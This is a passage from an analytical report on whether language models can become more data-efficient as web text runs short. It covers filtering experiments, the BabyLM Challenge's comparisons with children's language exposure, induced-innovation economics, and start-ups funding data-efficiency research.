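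Experiments in German gave similar results with less text. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Models trained on the best 5% of German web pages, 28 billion tokens repeated 3.6 times, averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks, against 34.4% for models trained on 100 billion fresh tokens from random pages. The advantage persisted after seven epochs. But models trained for 4.8 epochs on 21 billion tokens selected by another group's filter did worse than those trained on random pages, so strict filtering helps only if the selected text is good enough to make up for the repetition.

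Mohri and colleagues found that filtering hurt larger models trained for longer. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on an unfiltered 670-million-token sample and on five filtered versions of it, tuning weight decay. They then measured loss on two filtered web corpora and a collection of model-written text. Unfiltered text gave the highest loss at low compute, but the lowest loss at high compute in models with at least 330 million parameters. With most of the filters, the 15-million-parameter model still had lower loss when trained on the filtered text, even after 100 billion training tokens.

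The strictest filter was at a severe disadvantage in this test because it left only about 14 million tokens. But when Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left, it still did worse than the unfiltered text. This is good evidence that a model with far more parameters than tokens should train on all the available text. Frontier models are far from that ratio. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about one parameter for every 150 tokens in DCLM's source.

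To estimate when unfiltered text would become the better choice for frontier runs, the team repeated its comparison with RefinedWeb, using up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on the smallest sample, three epochs on 2 billion tokens and ten on 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer epochs. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens, the team estimates that unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Training runs would reach that level in 2030 if their compute grew fivefold a year, but it will probably take longer, since a forecast that Mohri and colleagues cite puts the largest run of 2030 at 10²⁹ FLOP.

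The 10³⁰ FLOP run would be strange. At the 600 training tokens per parameter assumed in one version, it would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for some 42 epochs on the whole crawl. At the four epochs assumed in the other version, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

### Do large models need clean text?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that the gain they measured from better corpora may shrink in large models. A bad page displaces something useful in a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model can store the noise and still learn whatever signal the page contains. They add that frontier models train on up to 100 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, so a strict filter would force dozens of epochs. They cite Mohri and colleagues for the claim that this gives worse results than a larger, dirtier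 corpus, but the claim holds only under a condition on compute, which they omit.

The capacity argument has experimental support. Mohri and colleagues added pages of shuffled words to the training text, in amounts up to eight times the original. These pages hurt the smallest model, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without them, except at the largest amount. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together. The team also proved, for a simple linear model, that unrelated tasks stop interfering once the model has enough capacity to represent them all. False statements are different, because a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. But in a small check on four exam subjects, the team found at least ten times as many web pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

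Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³, even when no text was repeated. If this trend continued, developers would stop using a quality classifier on RefinedWeb-style text at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that frontier runs have already passed. But the largest runs behind the trend used only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and found none that they could distinguish from noise. They suspect that extrapolation explains the difference.

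Evidence is mixed on whether overtraining reduces or increases the gain from filtering. Mizrahi and colleagues designed a filter around 39 benchmarks and tested 7-billion-parameter models on ten others. Filtering raised the average test score by 4.9 points after 140 billion training tokens, but by only 1.7 points after 1.4 trillion. Part of the drop may be because points are harder to gain at higher scores. Fang and colleagues, however, found that models with more training tokens per parameter gained more from cleaner text and could repeat it more times before losing that advantage. If the corpus is fixed, training for longer also means more epochs. Patel and Han's argument depends on those extra epochs, which matter only when the corpus is small compared with the training run.

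Whether strict filtering appears to save tokens depends as much on the choice of test as on the size of the model. The studies that favour strict filters mostly measure benchmark scores, and the classifiers tend to select text that resembles benchmark questions. Mohri and colleagues measured loss, although they report roughly the same trends on three easy benchmarks. The filter that Mizrahi and colleagues aimed at ten benchmarks gave the best scores on those ten but did worse than DCLM-Baseline on 39 others (44.2% against 46.3%). A filter can therefore save tokens for the abilities its designers test while wasting text that would have taught other abilities.

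A developer can also avoid a single cut-off. Fang and colleagues gave better pages more copies in the training set and worse pages fewer. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.1 to 41.2 when they had only about twice as many tokens as the run needed, many of them near-copies. Rewriting low-quality pages can also recover some of what a filter rejects.

The choice of filter also determines how much text remains. Applying DCLM-Baseline's 1.6% retention rate to the indexed web's 510 trillion raw tokens would leave about 8 trillion, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. RefinedWeb's 10% would leave about 50 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers can use 10% to 40%, so their median exhaustion date of 2028 already depends on fairly loose filtering. Loosening a strict filter therefore does not postpone that date, and a developer who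 kept the strictest filters would run short of fresh text years earlier.

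## What does human language learning say about the possible gain?

The methods covered so far stretch the largest corpora by modest factors at best. But children learn to speak fluently from tens of millions of words, and some start-ups cite the gap between children and models as a sign of how much data efficiency could improve. How strong this evidence is depends on how researchers count the words, which models they compare with people, and what else children learn from.

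### How many words a person hears and reads

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears, so researchers extrapolate from samples. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) takes about a million words of speech a month as a soft upper bound, citing work by Roy and colleagues and by Dupoux. His lower bound, for children who hear little speech, is about 100,000 words a month, based on Bergelson and colleagues' analysis of North American babies. For keen readers he adds two or three 100,000-word books a week. In the code for his chart, posted online as *Figure from Frank (2024) "Bridging the Data Gap"* (mcfrank, 2024), he counts this reading from age five, at 13 million words a year.

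A 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues falls between these bounds. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports its estimate as 2 to 7 million words a year, counting all speech around the child, including overheard speech. The table adds up each estimate.

| Age | Frank, lower bound | Gilkerson and colleagues, speech only | Frank, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
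| 5 | 6 million | 10–35 million | 60 million |
| 10 | 12 million | 20–70 million | 185 million |
| 20 | 24 million | 40–140 million | 435 million |

The figures for age 20 are the weakest, because they apply a single yearly rate for speech across two decades. The lower bound also includes no reading, so it is too low for almost anyone who went to school.

### How large the gap is

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, the rate in Frank's code, that is about 34 trillion words. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to about 225 billion words. Dividing by Frank's bounds gives these ratios of model words to human words:

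| Age | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,800 to 38,000 | 560,000 to 5.6 million |
| 10 | 1,200 to 19,000 | 180,000 to 2.8 million |
| 20 | 520 to 9,400 | 78,000 to 1.4 million |

The largest human-to-model ratio in the table is about 10,000 times the smallest, so a ratio means little without the age, person and model it refers to. Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude in 2023. Larger training corpora have since widened it to between five and seven orders of magnitude, with no change in how efficiently people learn language.

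The right comparison between people and models depends on the skill. Five-year-olds can hold conversations but can't pass exams, so they should be compared with the smallest model that writes fluent text, which is probably smaller than GPT-3. A 20-year-old is a better match for exam scores, but few people, if any, could equal DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 90.1% across all 57 subjects of MMLU. Frank also warns that children usually get simple tests with a lot of support, while developers test models on complex reasoning. He expects a gap in data efficiency to remain under fairer tests, because adults can pass most of the models' tests after hearing and reading far fewer words.

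### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, tests what neural networks can learn from a human amount of text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The larger limit is the organisers' rounded-up estimate of how many words a child hears by age 12, and the smaller one corresponds to a child's first two to five years. About 56% of the original corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, such as film subtitles.

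The organisers scored the 162 models in the first round mainly on three kinds of test. BLiMP gives the model pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. GLUE is a set of tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, and entrants train their model further on each task before it is tested. MSGS tests whether a model relies on grammar or on surface clues. The model first learns to label sentences in which an adjective always appears together with the word "the", as in "The big dog barked". It then has to label "A big dog barked", which has an adjective but no "the". A score of 1 means that the model always follows the grammar, and −1 that it always follows the surface clue.

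| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Best baseline, Strict | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Best baseline, Strict-Small | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

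ELC-BERT, by Charpentier and Samuel, won both tracks. Like Google's BERT, it learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. Each layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, and the rest of the design combines several known improvements to the transformer. Training ran for over 450 epochs on 100 million words and over 2,000 on 10 million.

Warstadt and colleagues report that the best model outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But its lead over Llama 2 comes entirely from MSGS, which makes up 20% of the overall score. The gap of 0.21 on that test adds 0.042, more than the total lead of 0.03. The organisers had also removed test questions containing words rare in the smaller corpus. The best model scored only about three points below people on BLiMP. This is good evidence that a network can learn English grammar from 100 million words, but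 the result provides little evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

With 10 million words, ELC-BERT beat the best baseline trained on 100 million, so its data-efficiency multiplier over that baseline was more than ten. But the baseline was weak, because the organisers trained it for 20 epochs with settings they expected entrants to improve on. ELC-BERT also processed ten times as many words, counting repeats.

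In the second round, GPT-BERT won by combining the hidden-word objective with next-token prediction. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), it scored 86.1% on BLiMP, about 2.5 points below people, but models did little better than chance on questions about basic world knowledge. Entries that used more compute tended to score higher. The organisers capped training at about ten epochs from 2025 because long runs favour well-funded teams and children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

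*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest published results, from the 2025 round. A diffusion model won the Strict track's language-task award with a score of 58.4, lower than the 63.0 of the organisers' baseline, which was the previous year's GPT-BERT retrained under the new cap. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3 against 57.3 for the best baseline. Some Strict models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but every entry scored below both that model and people on GLUE.

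*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth round that keeps the same limits and adds a track mixing English, Dutch and Chinese. The workshop is scheduled for 24 to 29 October 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on one Strict-Small entry, describes the contest mainly as a setting for comparing training methods, in which entrants aren't expected to simulate a child.

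### What carried over to larger models

The organisers hoped that small, cheap runs would help researchers improve training recipes before scaling them up. In their reports, they name no winning recipe that anyone has since trained on a large corpus. Ideas seem to have moved mostly from wider research into the competition. The components of ELC-BERT came from earlier transformer research, and the 2025 winners included a mixture-of-experts model and a diffusion model.

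One pattern that agrees with larger experiments is that changing the objective or the architecture helped more than reordering the text. The studies of diffusion and masked inputs also found gains on scarce text, though their corpora were still far smaller than those used for frontier models.

The long training runs are much harder to carry over because, like q0, they rely on far more parameters per token than frontier models have. The Strict version of GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters, or 0.9 for each unique token. At that ratio, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens calls for a model of 9 trillion parameters, and ten epochs would take

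6 × 9 trillion × 100 trillion ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is 11 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's compute. Training for 450 epochs, as the 2023 winner did, would take nearly 500 times Grok 4's compute.

When Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing BabyLM entries with prompts alone, they also found that the models did not learn reliably from examples in the prompt, an ability that large models depend on. They cite a study by Olsson and colleagues in which the mechanism for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The contest's cap of one billion words, repeats included, is about 1.3 billion tokens. A method that helps with grammar at this scale may therefore do nothing for the abilities that developers most want from a larger corpus.

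### What children have besides words

Children see, touch and hear what people are talking about, and this may reduce the amount of language they need. BabyLM gives little support for the idea so far. No entry trained on images with captions beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and the only such entry in 2025 averaged 19.9 on the text tests, against 31.1 for the best baseline. The organisers dropped the separate track for these entries in 2026. But Ganescu and colleagues did beat the baselines in a 2025 workshop paper, and they argued that the image data supplied by the organisers had held entrants back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects.

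*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* points out that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, so vision can't be essential for grammar. It may matter more for knowledge of the world. A toddler doesn't need to read to find out that a cup pushed off a table falls, and BabyLM models mostly lack this kind of knowledge.

Adults also respond to what children say, and they often simplify their own speech. In 2025, BabyLM let entrants try this with a larger model as the adult. In the winning system, a small model wrote the end of a story, and a Llama model graded it for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 37.6 on the text tests, compared with 36.2 for a plain GPT-2 and 43.5 for the best GPT-BERT, neither of which had a teacher. This is weak evidence against feedback, because nobody combined feedback with the strongest architecture. It also wasn't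 a test of human-like data efficiency, because the teacher had learned from trillions of tokens.

The evidence for simplified language is stronger. Frank cites TinyStories, a corpus of children's stories with a restricted vocabulary. Very small models trained on it became surprisingly competent. The same caveat applies, because a large language model wrote the stories.

Children also choose what to attend to, presumably things they are ready to learn. Researchers have imitated this mainly with curriculum learning, which presents text in order of difficulty. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried it, ordering sentences by length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, and most found no consistent gain. A fixed order chosen by a researcher is different from a learner's own choice. The 2025 Strict-Small winner came closer to that by hiding the words that the model found hardest to predict, and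 it gained one point over the baseline. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), by a participant in the 2024 round, is more positive about borrowing from human learning and reports that recombining text in new ways can partly make up for a small corpus.

The comparison is also unfair to models because they know far more facts than any person. A keen reader who reads 13 million words a year would need 2.6 million years to read V4.1-Flash's training text. Better learning could let a model remember a fact after fewer readings, but it can't supply facts missing from the text. The human ratio therefore can't be a target for a model meant to answer questions about everything. It is more relevant to skills such as grammar, conversation and reasoning, which people learn from little text.

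Evolution may also give children a head start. In Frank's account, infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, people and events, or with brains wired to acquire it very quickly. A language model starts from random parameters, so pretraining may have to supply what children inherit as well as what they learn. Nobody knows how many words of text a model would need to make up for the inherited part.

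### Do models generalize worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever thinks evolution explains only part of the difference. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*), he said "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them with a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practises for 100.

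Sutskever argues that evolution may have given people an enormous advantage in seeing and moving, because animals have needed to do both for hundreds of millions of years. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours relies on that advantage. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have helped in the same way. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general learning method and not just more built-in knowledge. He thinks the same probably holds for language.

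Recent skills may still draw on older ones. A programmer plans, keeps track of objects and guesses what other people intended, all of which could have helped human ancestors survive. Evolution can't have produced an instinct for a skill this recent, but people may inherit abilities that make it easier to learn. People also learn mathematics from teaching methods and textbooks that earlier generations refined for human learners.

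The comparison also depends on when we start counting a learner's experience. A person who learns programming in 100 hours already has 20 years of life experience. A pretrained model can also learn some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 could in 2020. Sutskever partly accepts this, saying that pretraining tries to play the roles of both evolution and childhood, but he thinks people know what they know more deeply. He supported this with anecdotes, such as a model that fixes one bug by bringing back another, but no measurements. The forum post *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* criticises him for predicting models that learn like humans, perhaps in as little as five years, while offering little evidence and sometimes admitting that nobody knows how to build them.

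A proper test would teach people and models the same unfamiliar skill from the same examples and count how many each needed. BabyLM controls the amount of text but not the learners' earlier experience. Sutskever's claim fits everyday experience with chatbots and may well be right, but it doesn't provide a multiplier for data efficiency.

Sutskever also calls people "a proof that it can be done". They prove that some physical system can learn fluent language from tens of millions of words, but not that a neural network can do so by the usual method of making small corrections to its parameters after each batch of text, or with an affordable amount of compute. Sutskever himself raises the possibility that neurons compute more than researchers think. Choshen and colleagues note that, by some estimates, BabyLM entries probably use no more computation than a child's brain.

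The BabyLM results are more direct evidence about gradient-trained networks, and they differ sharply by skill. Networks trained on 100 million words come close to people on grammar. A 2025 study by Askari and colleagues found that they fall well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation. On basic world knowledge, entries in 2025 still scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

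The human example also doesn't show when any gain might arrive. BabyLM's top scores on BLiMP have stayed around 86% since 2023, and in 2025 no entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winning recipe on the language tasks. This is only weak evidence of slow progress, because the top BLiMP scores are already within two or three points of human performance and only 15 teams took part in 2025.

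## Will scarcity redirect research toward data efficiency?

The human example suggests that better ways of learning from text exist, but somebody has to pay researchers to look for them. As text becomes scarcer relative to compute, the reward for finding such methods should rise. Economists have a theory of how scarcity redirects invention and have tested it on energy.

### How scarcity steers invention

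*Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) traces the theory of induced innovation to the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The argument is incomplete, because scarcity also shrinks the market for inventions that use the input. An invention that doubles what a model learns per token is worth less when there are few tokens to apply it to.

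*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) models two forces that steer research. The price effect draws research toward the scarce input, because goods made with it sell for more. The market-size effect draws research toward the abundant input, because an invention that works with it has more uses. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other. They can swap the inputs fairly freely when σ is above 1, but each input is hard to do without when σ is below 1.

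Acemoglu's lecture notes, *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), give the steps for skilled and unskilled labour. The same equations apply to unique text U and compute C. Let n_text be the stock of inventions that make each token more useful, and n_comp the stock that does the same for each operation. Leaving out constants, a new text invention is worth this much relative to a new compute invention:

V_text/V_comp = [(n_text·U)/(n_comp·C)]^(-1/σ) × (U/C)

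The first factor is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. Suppose that compute grows tenfold while text stays fixed, so U/C falls to a tenth. If σ is 0.5, the price effect multiplies the relative value by 10² = 100 and the market-size effect multiplies it by 0.1, so text inventions become ten times as valuable relative to compute inventions. Firms then move researchers to text. As n_text grows, the shortage eases and the price effect weakens, until both kinds of research pay equally well again. At that point

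n_text/n_comp = constant × (U/C)^(σ−1)

| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative value of text research at first | Long-run change in n_text/n_comp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×100 | ×0.1 | ×10 | ×3.2 |
| 1 | ×10 | ×0.1 | ×1 | ×1 |
| 2 | ×3.2 | ×0.1 | ×0.32 | ×0.1 |

Scarce training text redirects research toward data efficiency only if compute is a poor substitute for text. Otherwise, developers use more compute, and research shifts toward using compute more efficiently.

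The constant also matters. It includes η^σ, where η is how many inventions a dollar of text research yields relative to a dollar of compute research. In one version of the model, past work in a field also makes further work there cheaper, which favours compute research because developers have spent years on saving compute.

### What energy prices did to invention

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tested the theory on US patents from 1970 to 1994 by measuring how the share of all patent applications in each of 11 energy technologies responded to current and past energy prices. Prices rose sharply in the first energy crisis, in 1973. Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

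Across the 11 technologies, the long-run elasticity was 0.354, so doubling energy prices raised patenting by only about 28% (2^0.354 ≈ 1.28), with more than half of that effect within five years. Popp's 2003 review attributes only about a third of the change in energy use after a price change to new inventions, and the rest to firms switching between existing inputs.

Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, estimated a response of similar size. A rise in natural gas prices equal to the estimated damage from the gas's carbon emissions would increase patents on clean electricity by about a third. Very few inventors held patents on both clean and dirty technologies, so higher prices could not simply move people from one to the other. Language-model researchers can probably switch more easily, because research on data efficiency and compute efficiency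 uses much the same code and chips.

Patenting in most of the energy technologies Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Later patents were less likely to be cited, which suggests that they gave other inventors less to build on. The 1998 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* adds that some of the early patents were probably for existing ideas that high prices had made worth selling. Research on scarce text looks similar so far. Weight decay, ensembles and parameter averaging were all familiar techniques before anyone tuned them for small corpora, so quick early gains from them are weak evidence of how long the gains will last.

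### Can compute stand in for text?

The Chinchilla law gives a rough value for σ. Its two penalties, for too few parameters and for too little text, add up in the same way as the inputs in a standard production function with constant elasticity. With both exponents near 0.36,

σ ≈ 1/(1 + 0.36) ≈ 0.74

This is the elasticity between text and parameters, but compute is proportional to parameters when a model trains once on a fixed corpus. A value below 1 fits the earlier calculation for Chinchilla, in which a little extra compute made up for halving the text, but the compute needed rose steeply with further cuts. In the small-corpus ensembles, too, each tenfold increase in compute replaced less text than the one before.

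At σ = 0.74, tenfold growth in compute on fixed text would raise the long-run ratio of text inventions to compute inventions by a factor of only 1.8 (10^0.26). If a dollar of text research yielded half as many inventions as a dollar of compute research, the ratio would start 40% lower, which would cancel most of that increase.

The calculation also assumes that developers care about predicting text, which is the weakest point in applying the theory to language models. Customers pay for abilities such as writing code, and developers can improve those through reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of compute but little new human text. For these abilities σ could well be above 1, in which case the theory predicts less research on learning from text as compute grows.

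Energy also had a visible price, whereas most web text has none because developers collect it for free. The closest equivalent is the extra compute a developer would need to reach the same performance with less text. At the compute-optimal point, losing one token requires essentially no extra compute, because the split between model size and training tokens already minimises compute. The extra compute stays small until text is well short and then rises steeply, so a developer who waited for that rise would start research late. However, developers can anticipate the shortage from forecasts, and restrictions on crawlers already make some of the best text harder to get.

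### Who keeps the gains?

In Acemoglu's model, every inventor holds a perpetual patent that nobody can infringe. Real inventors keep much less of the value of their inventions. According to Popp's review, the median energy patent saved its users $14.5 million in the long run, while industry spent about $2.25 million on research per patent, and other firms could build on the knowledge for free.

A training recipe is probably easier to copy than a solar panel. The right weight decay, for example, is one number that an employee can take to a new job. Rivals can also distil a model's abilities from its output without learning how its developer trained it. Secrecy protects a discovery for a while, which may be why the developers of the strongest models disclose so little.

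Copying should reduce the rewards for research on compute efficiency and data efficiency about equally, so it lowers the total amount of research more than it changes the direction. Large developers also have a reason to fund research on data efficiency even if the method leaks. When σ is below 1, getting more from each token makes compute more valuable, and a competitor who copies the method still lacks the chips. A start-up with few chips depends far more on keeping its method secret.

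### The new companies

The clearest sign of money moving toward data efficiency is Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco start-up that the brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded with Aidan Smith in late 2025. It raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). In October it announced another $1 billion, and Bloomberg reported a valuation of $6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026). The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes plans for new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the method of small corrections by which nearly all neural networks learn. The founders start from their estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more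 data-efficient than current models.

Only part of the $1.18 billion will go to that search. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and quotes Asher Spector's thesis that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply". UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* describes software that mixes memory-limited tasks with heavy computation so that chips sit idle less often, which saves compute but not training text.

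The intended customers are also mainly in fields where data are already scarce, rather than developers who have used up the web. The Decoder lists robotics, retail and science. Asher Spector has argued that a model a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to deploy in the economy. That would be true only if data were the sole obstacle to deployment, but the narrower claim that demand is strongest in fields with little data is consistent with the experiments on scarce text.

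Core Automation has a similar aim. Jerry Tworek, its founder and a former senior researcher at OpenAI, wants models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. In January 2026 he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. He says he left OpenAI because it no longer prioritized this kind of fundamental research. He has an incentive to say so while raising money, but if he is right, scarcity has not yet redirected research at OpenAI, which should be among the first companies affected. Q Labs, which runs the Slowrun contest, also works on data efficiency.

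Investors' enthusiasm is ambiguous evidence of a shift toward data efficiency. GV's *Better Wings*, in which Google's venture fund explains its investment in Flapping Airplanes, criticises a "scale orthodoxy" at the large laboratories but notes that some investors have backed both those laboratories and Flapping Airplanes. These investors are hedging between the two approaches. Research-first start-ups with other aims have also raised large sums, including about $1 billion for Yann LeCun's AMI Labs in March 2026 and $200 million for Mirendil in June. Some of the fourfold rise in Flapping Airplanes' valuation therefore probably reflects a general appetite for research-first start-ups.

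Academic interest in data efficiency has grown, though nobody has published a full count. For example, Hernandez and colleagues published a study of repeated training text in 2022, Muennighoff and Xue each led one in 2023, and at least four teams published such studies in 2026. Part of the increase may simply reflect the growth of machine-learning research as a whole. But the BabyLM competition drew about half as many teams in 2025 as in 2023.

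### Buying data instead

Developers can also respond to scarcity by paying for more data. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a Chinese report on the market for training data, puts the value of Snorkel AI above $3.5 billion, three times its level a year earlier, after an 18-fold rise in revenue. Snorkel used to sell labelling tools and now sells finished training sets. Mecka AI, which records people's everyday movements for makers of humanoid robots, raised $60 million in a round led by Sequoia, which also invested in Flapping Airplanes. By Millidge's figures, Scale AI and Surge AI together took in more in a year than Flapping Airplanes has raised.

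This fits the energy case, where most of the response came from switching inputs. But expert-made data mostly improve a model's performance on particular tasks and do little to reduce the amount of general text it needs.

Some data companies sell a different kind of data efficiency. Snorkel's specialists write rules, and a program applies them to produce many labelled examples. In a project with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, eight rules classified patients' records by the cancer protein HER-2 with 93% accuracy. The team checked and improved the rules using 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. This approach saves experts' time, which token counts don't measure.

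Synthetic text and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and is graded) compete with data-efficiency research for budgets. Both turn abundant compute into training material without requiring a better learning method, so a developer under commercial pressure will probably prefer them to research that may find nothing.

More research funding does not guarantee results either. During the energy crises, the US government greatly expanded its programme to make synthetic fuels from coal. Patents on turning coal into gas increased, but the programme ended without success. In a 1998 draft, Popp attributes the failure to increased spending on a technology with limited prospects. He estimates that federal research spending had to rise by over $100 million to produce one extra private patent, while private firms spent about $1 million per patent. High demand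 helps only where further scientific progress is possible. The experiments show that data efficiency can be improved for small corpora, but the prospects for corpora of trillions of tokens are much less clear.

### Would automated research help?

AI systems that design and run experiments would be most useful where trials are short and the result is a single number. Research on training with scarce text fits this description well. A trial in Slowrun's one-hour track uses eight chips for an hour, so 1,000 chips could run 3,000 trials a day.

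Running that many trials would also turn up settings that do well on the held-out text by luck, and researchers would need fresh test text to catch them. Checking the best settings on much larger corpora would still be the slower step, since it takes a great deal of compute no matter how quickly someone came up with the idea.

Automation would also speed up research on compute efficiency, where small trials are just as short. In Acemoglu's model, the direction of research changes only if one field gains more than the other. If automation made text research twice as productive relative to compute research, the long-run balance would shift toward text by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.74). But automation is at least as likely to help compute research more. Developers have tested many compute-saving recipes in very large runs, so an automated researcher would have good evidence about which small results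 carry over to that scale. There is no such evidence yet for methods that stretch scarce text.

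## How fast must data efficiency grow, and will it?

Research on learning more from scarce text will matter for the largest models only if data efficiency improves about as fast as the shortage grows. The required rate depends on how quickly compute and the supply of text are growing.

### The required rate

By the square-root rule, if pretraining compute grows by a factor of c each year, demand for text grows by √c, while the supply grows by about 1.03. Until the largest runs use the whole stock, developers can simply collect more text. After that, the data-efficiency multiplier has to grow each year by

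e = √c/1.03

Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, so data efficiency would have to grow by a factor of 2/1.03 ≈ 1.94 a year. Each year's models would have to learn as much from one token as the previous year's models learned from almost two.

A one-time multiplier m covers ln(m)/ln(e) years of this growth. The table gives this number of years for three multipliers from earlier experiments: 1.8 for the best rewriting method on filtered, well-repeated text, 5.17 for the extrapolated ensemble, and 12.9 for the Slowrun record.

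| Compute growth per year | Growth in demand for text | Required gain in data efficiency | Years bought by 1.8 | Years bought by 5.17 | Years bought by 12.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.24 | 2.17 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 2.00 | 1.94 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 times | 1.73 | 1.68 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.1 |

The top two rows match the range of four to five times a year in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. These rates are far above what has been achieved so far. Better recipes have raised learning per token by roughly 11% a year, and by 24% at most. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.94 times a year is six times as fast as 11% growth and three times as fast as 24% growth.

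The years in the table assume that the multipliers hold at full scale, which nobody has shown. The 12.9 is also measured against a single pass over the text. The 2028 forecast already allows for four epochs, and measured against those, the multiplier is about 3.2, or 1.8 years at fourfold growth. The 5.17 doesn't have this problem, but it assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. The five-model ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained reached 3.75, or two years.

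If data efficiency grew more slowly than required, progress would slow but not stop, because developers could use the extra compute to train larger models. Suppose that a model with 15 trillion parameters trains on 300 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and that compute then grows fourfold a year with no more text. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, 16 times the compute after two years lowers the loss as much as a tenfold increase would if text were plentiful. After four years, 256 times the compute lowers it as much as a 34-fold increase would. Villalobos and colleagues expect the gains from this approach to level off at the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute. The Chinchilla formula probably becomes too optimistic well before that point, because the four-year model has only 0.08 tokens per parameter, far outside the range of the fitted runs.

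### Why the gains don't multiply

Multiplying the best figures for repetition (3.4), ensembles (5.17), rewriting (1.8) and masked inputs (1.29) gives 41, enough for five and a half years at fourfold growth, but this counts some gains twice. The 5.17 figure already combines extra epochs, heavier weight decay, larger models and ensembles, and its baseline had repeated the text four to eight times. Masked inputs and weight decay both discourage memorisation, so whichever is added second helps less. Rewriting overlaps less, since it still gave at least 1.5 on top of an unlimited ensemble.

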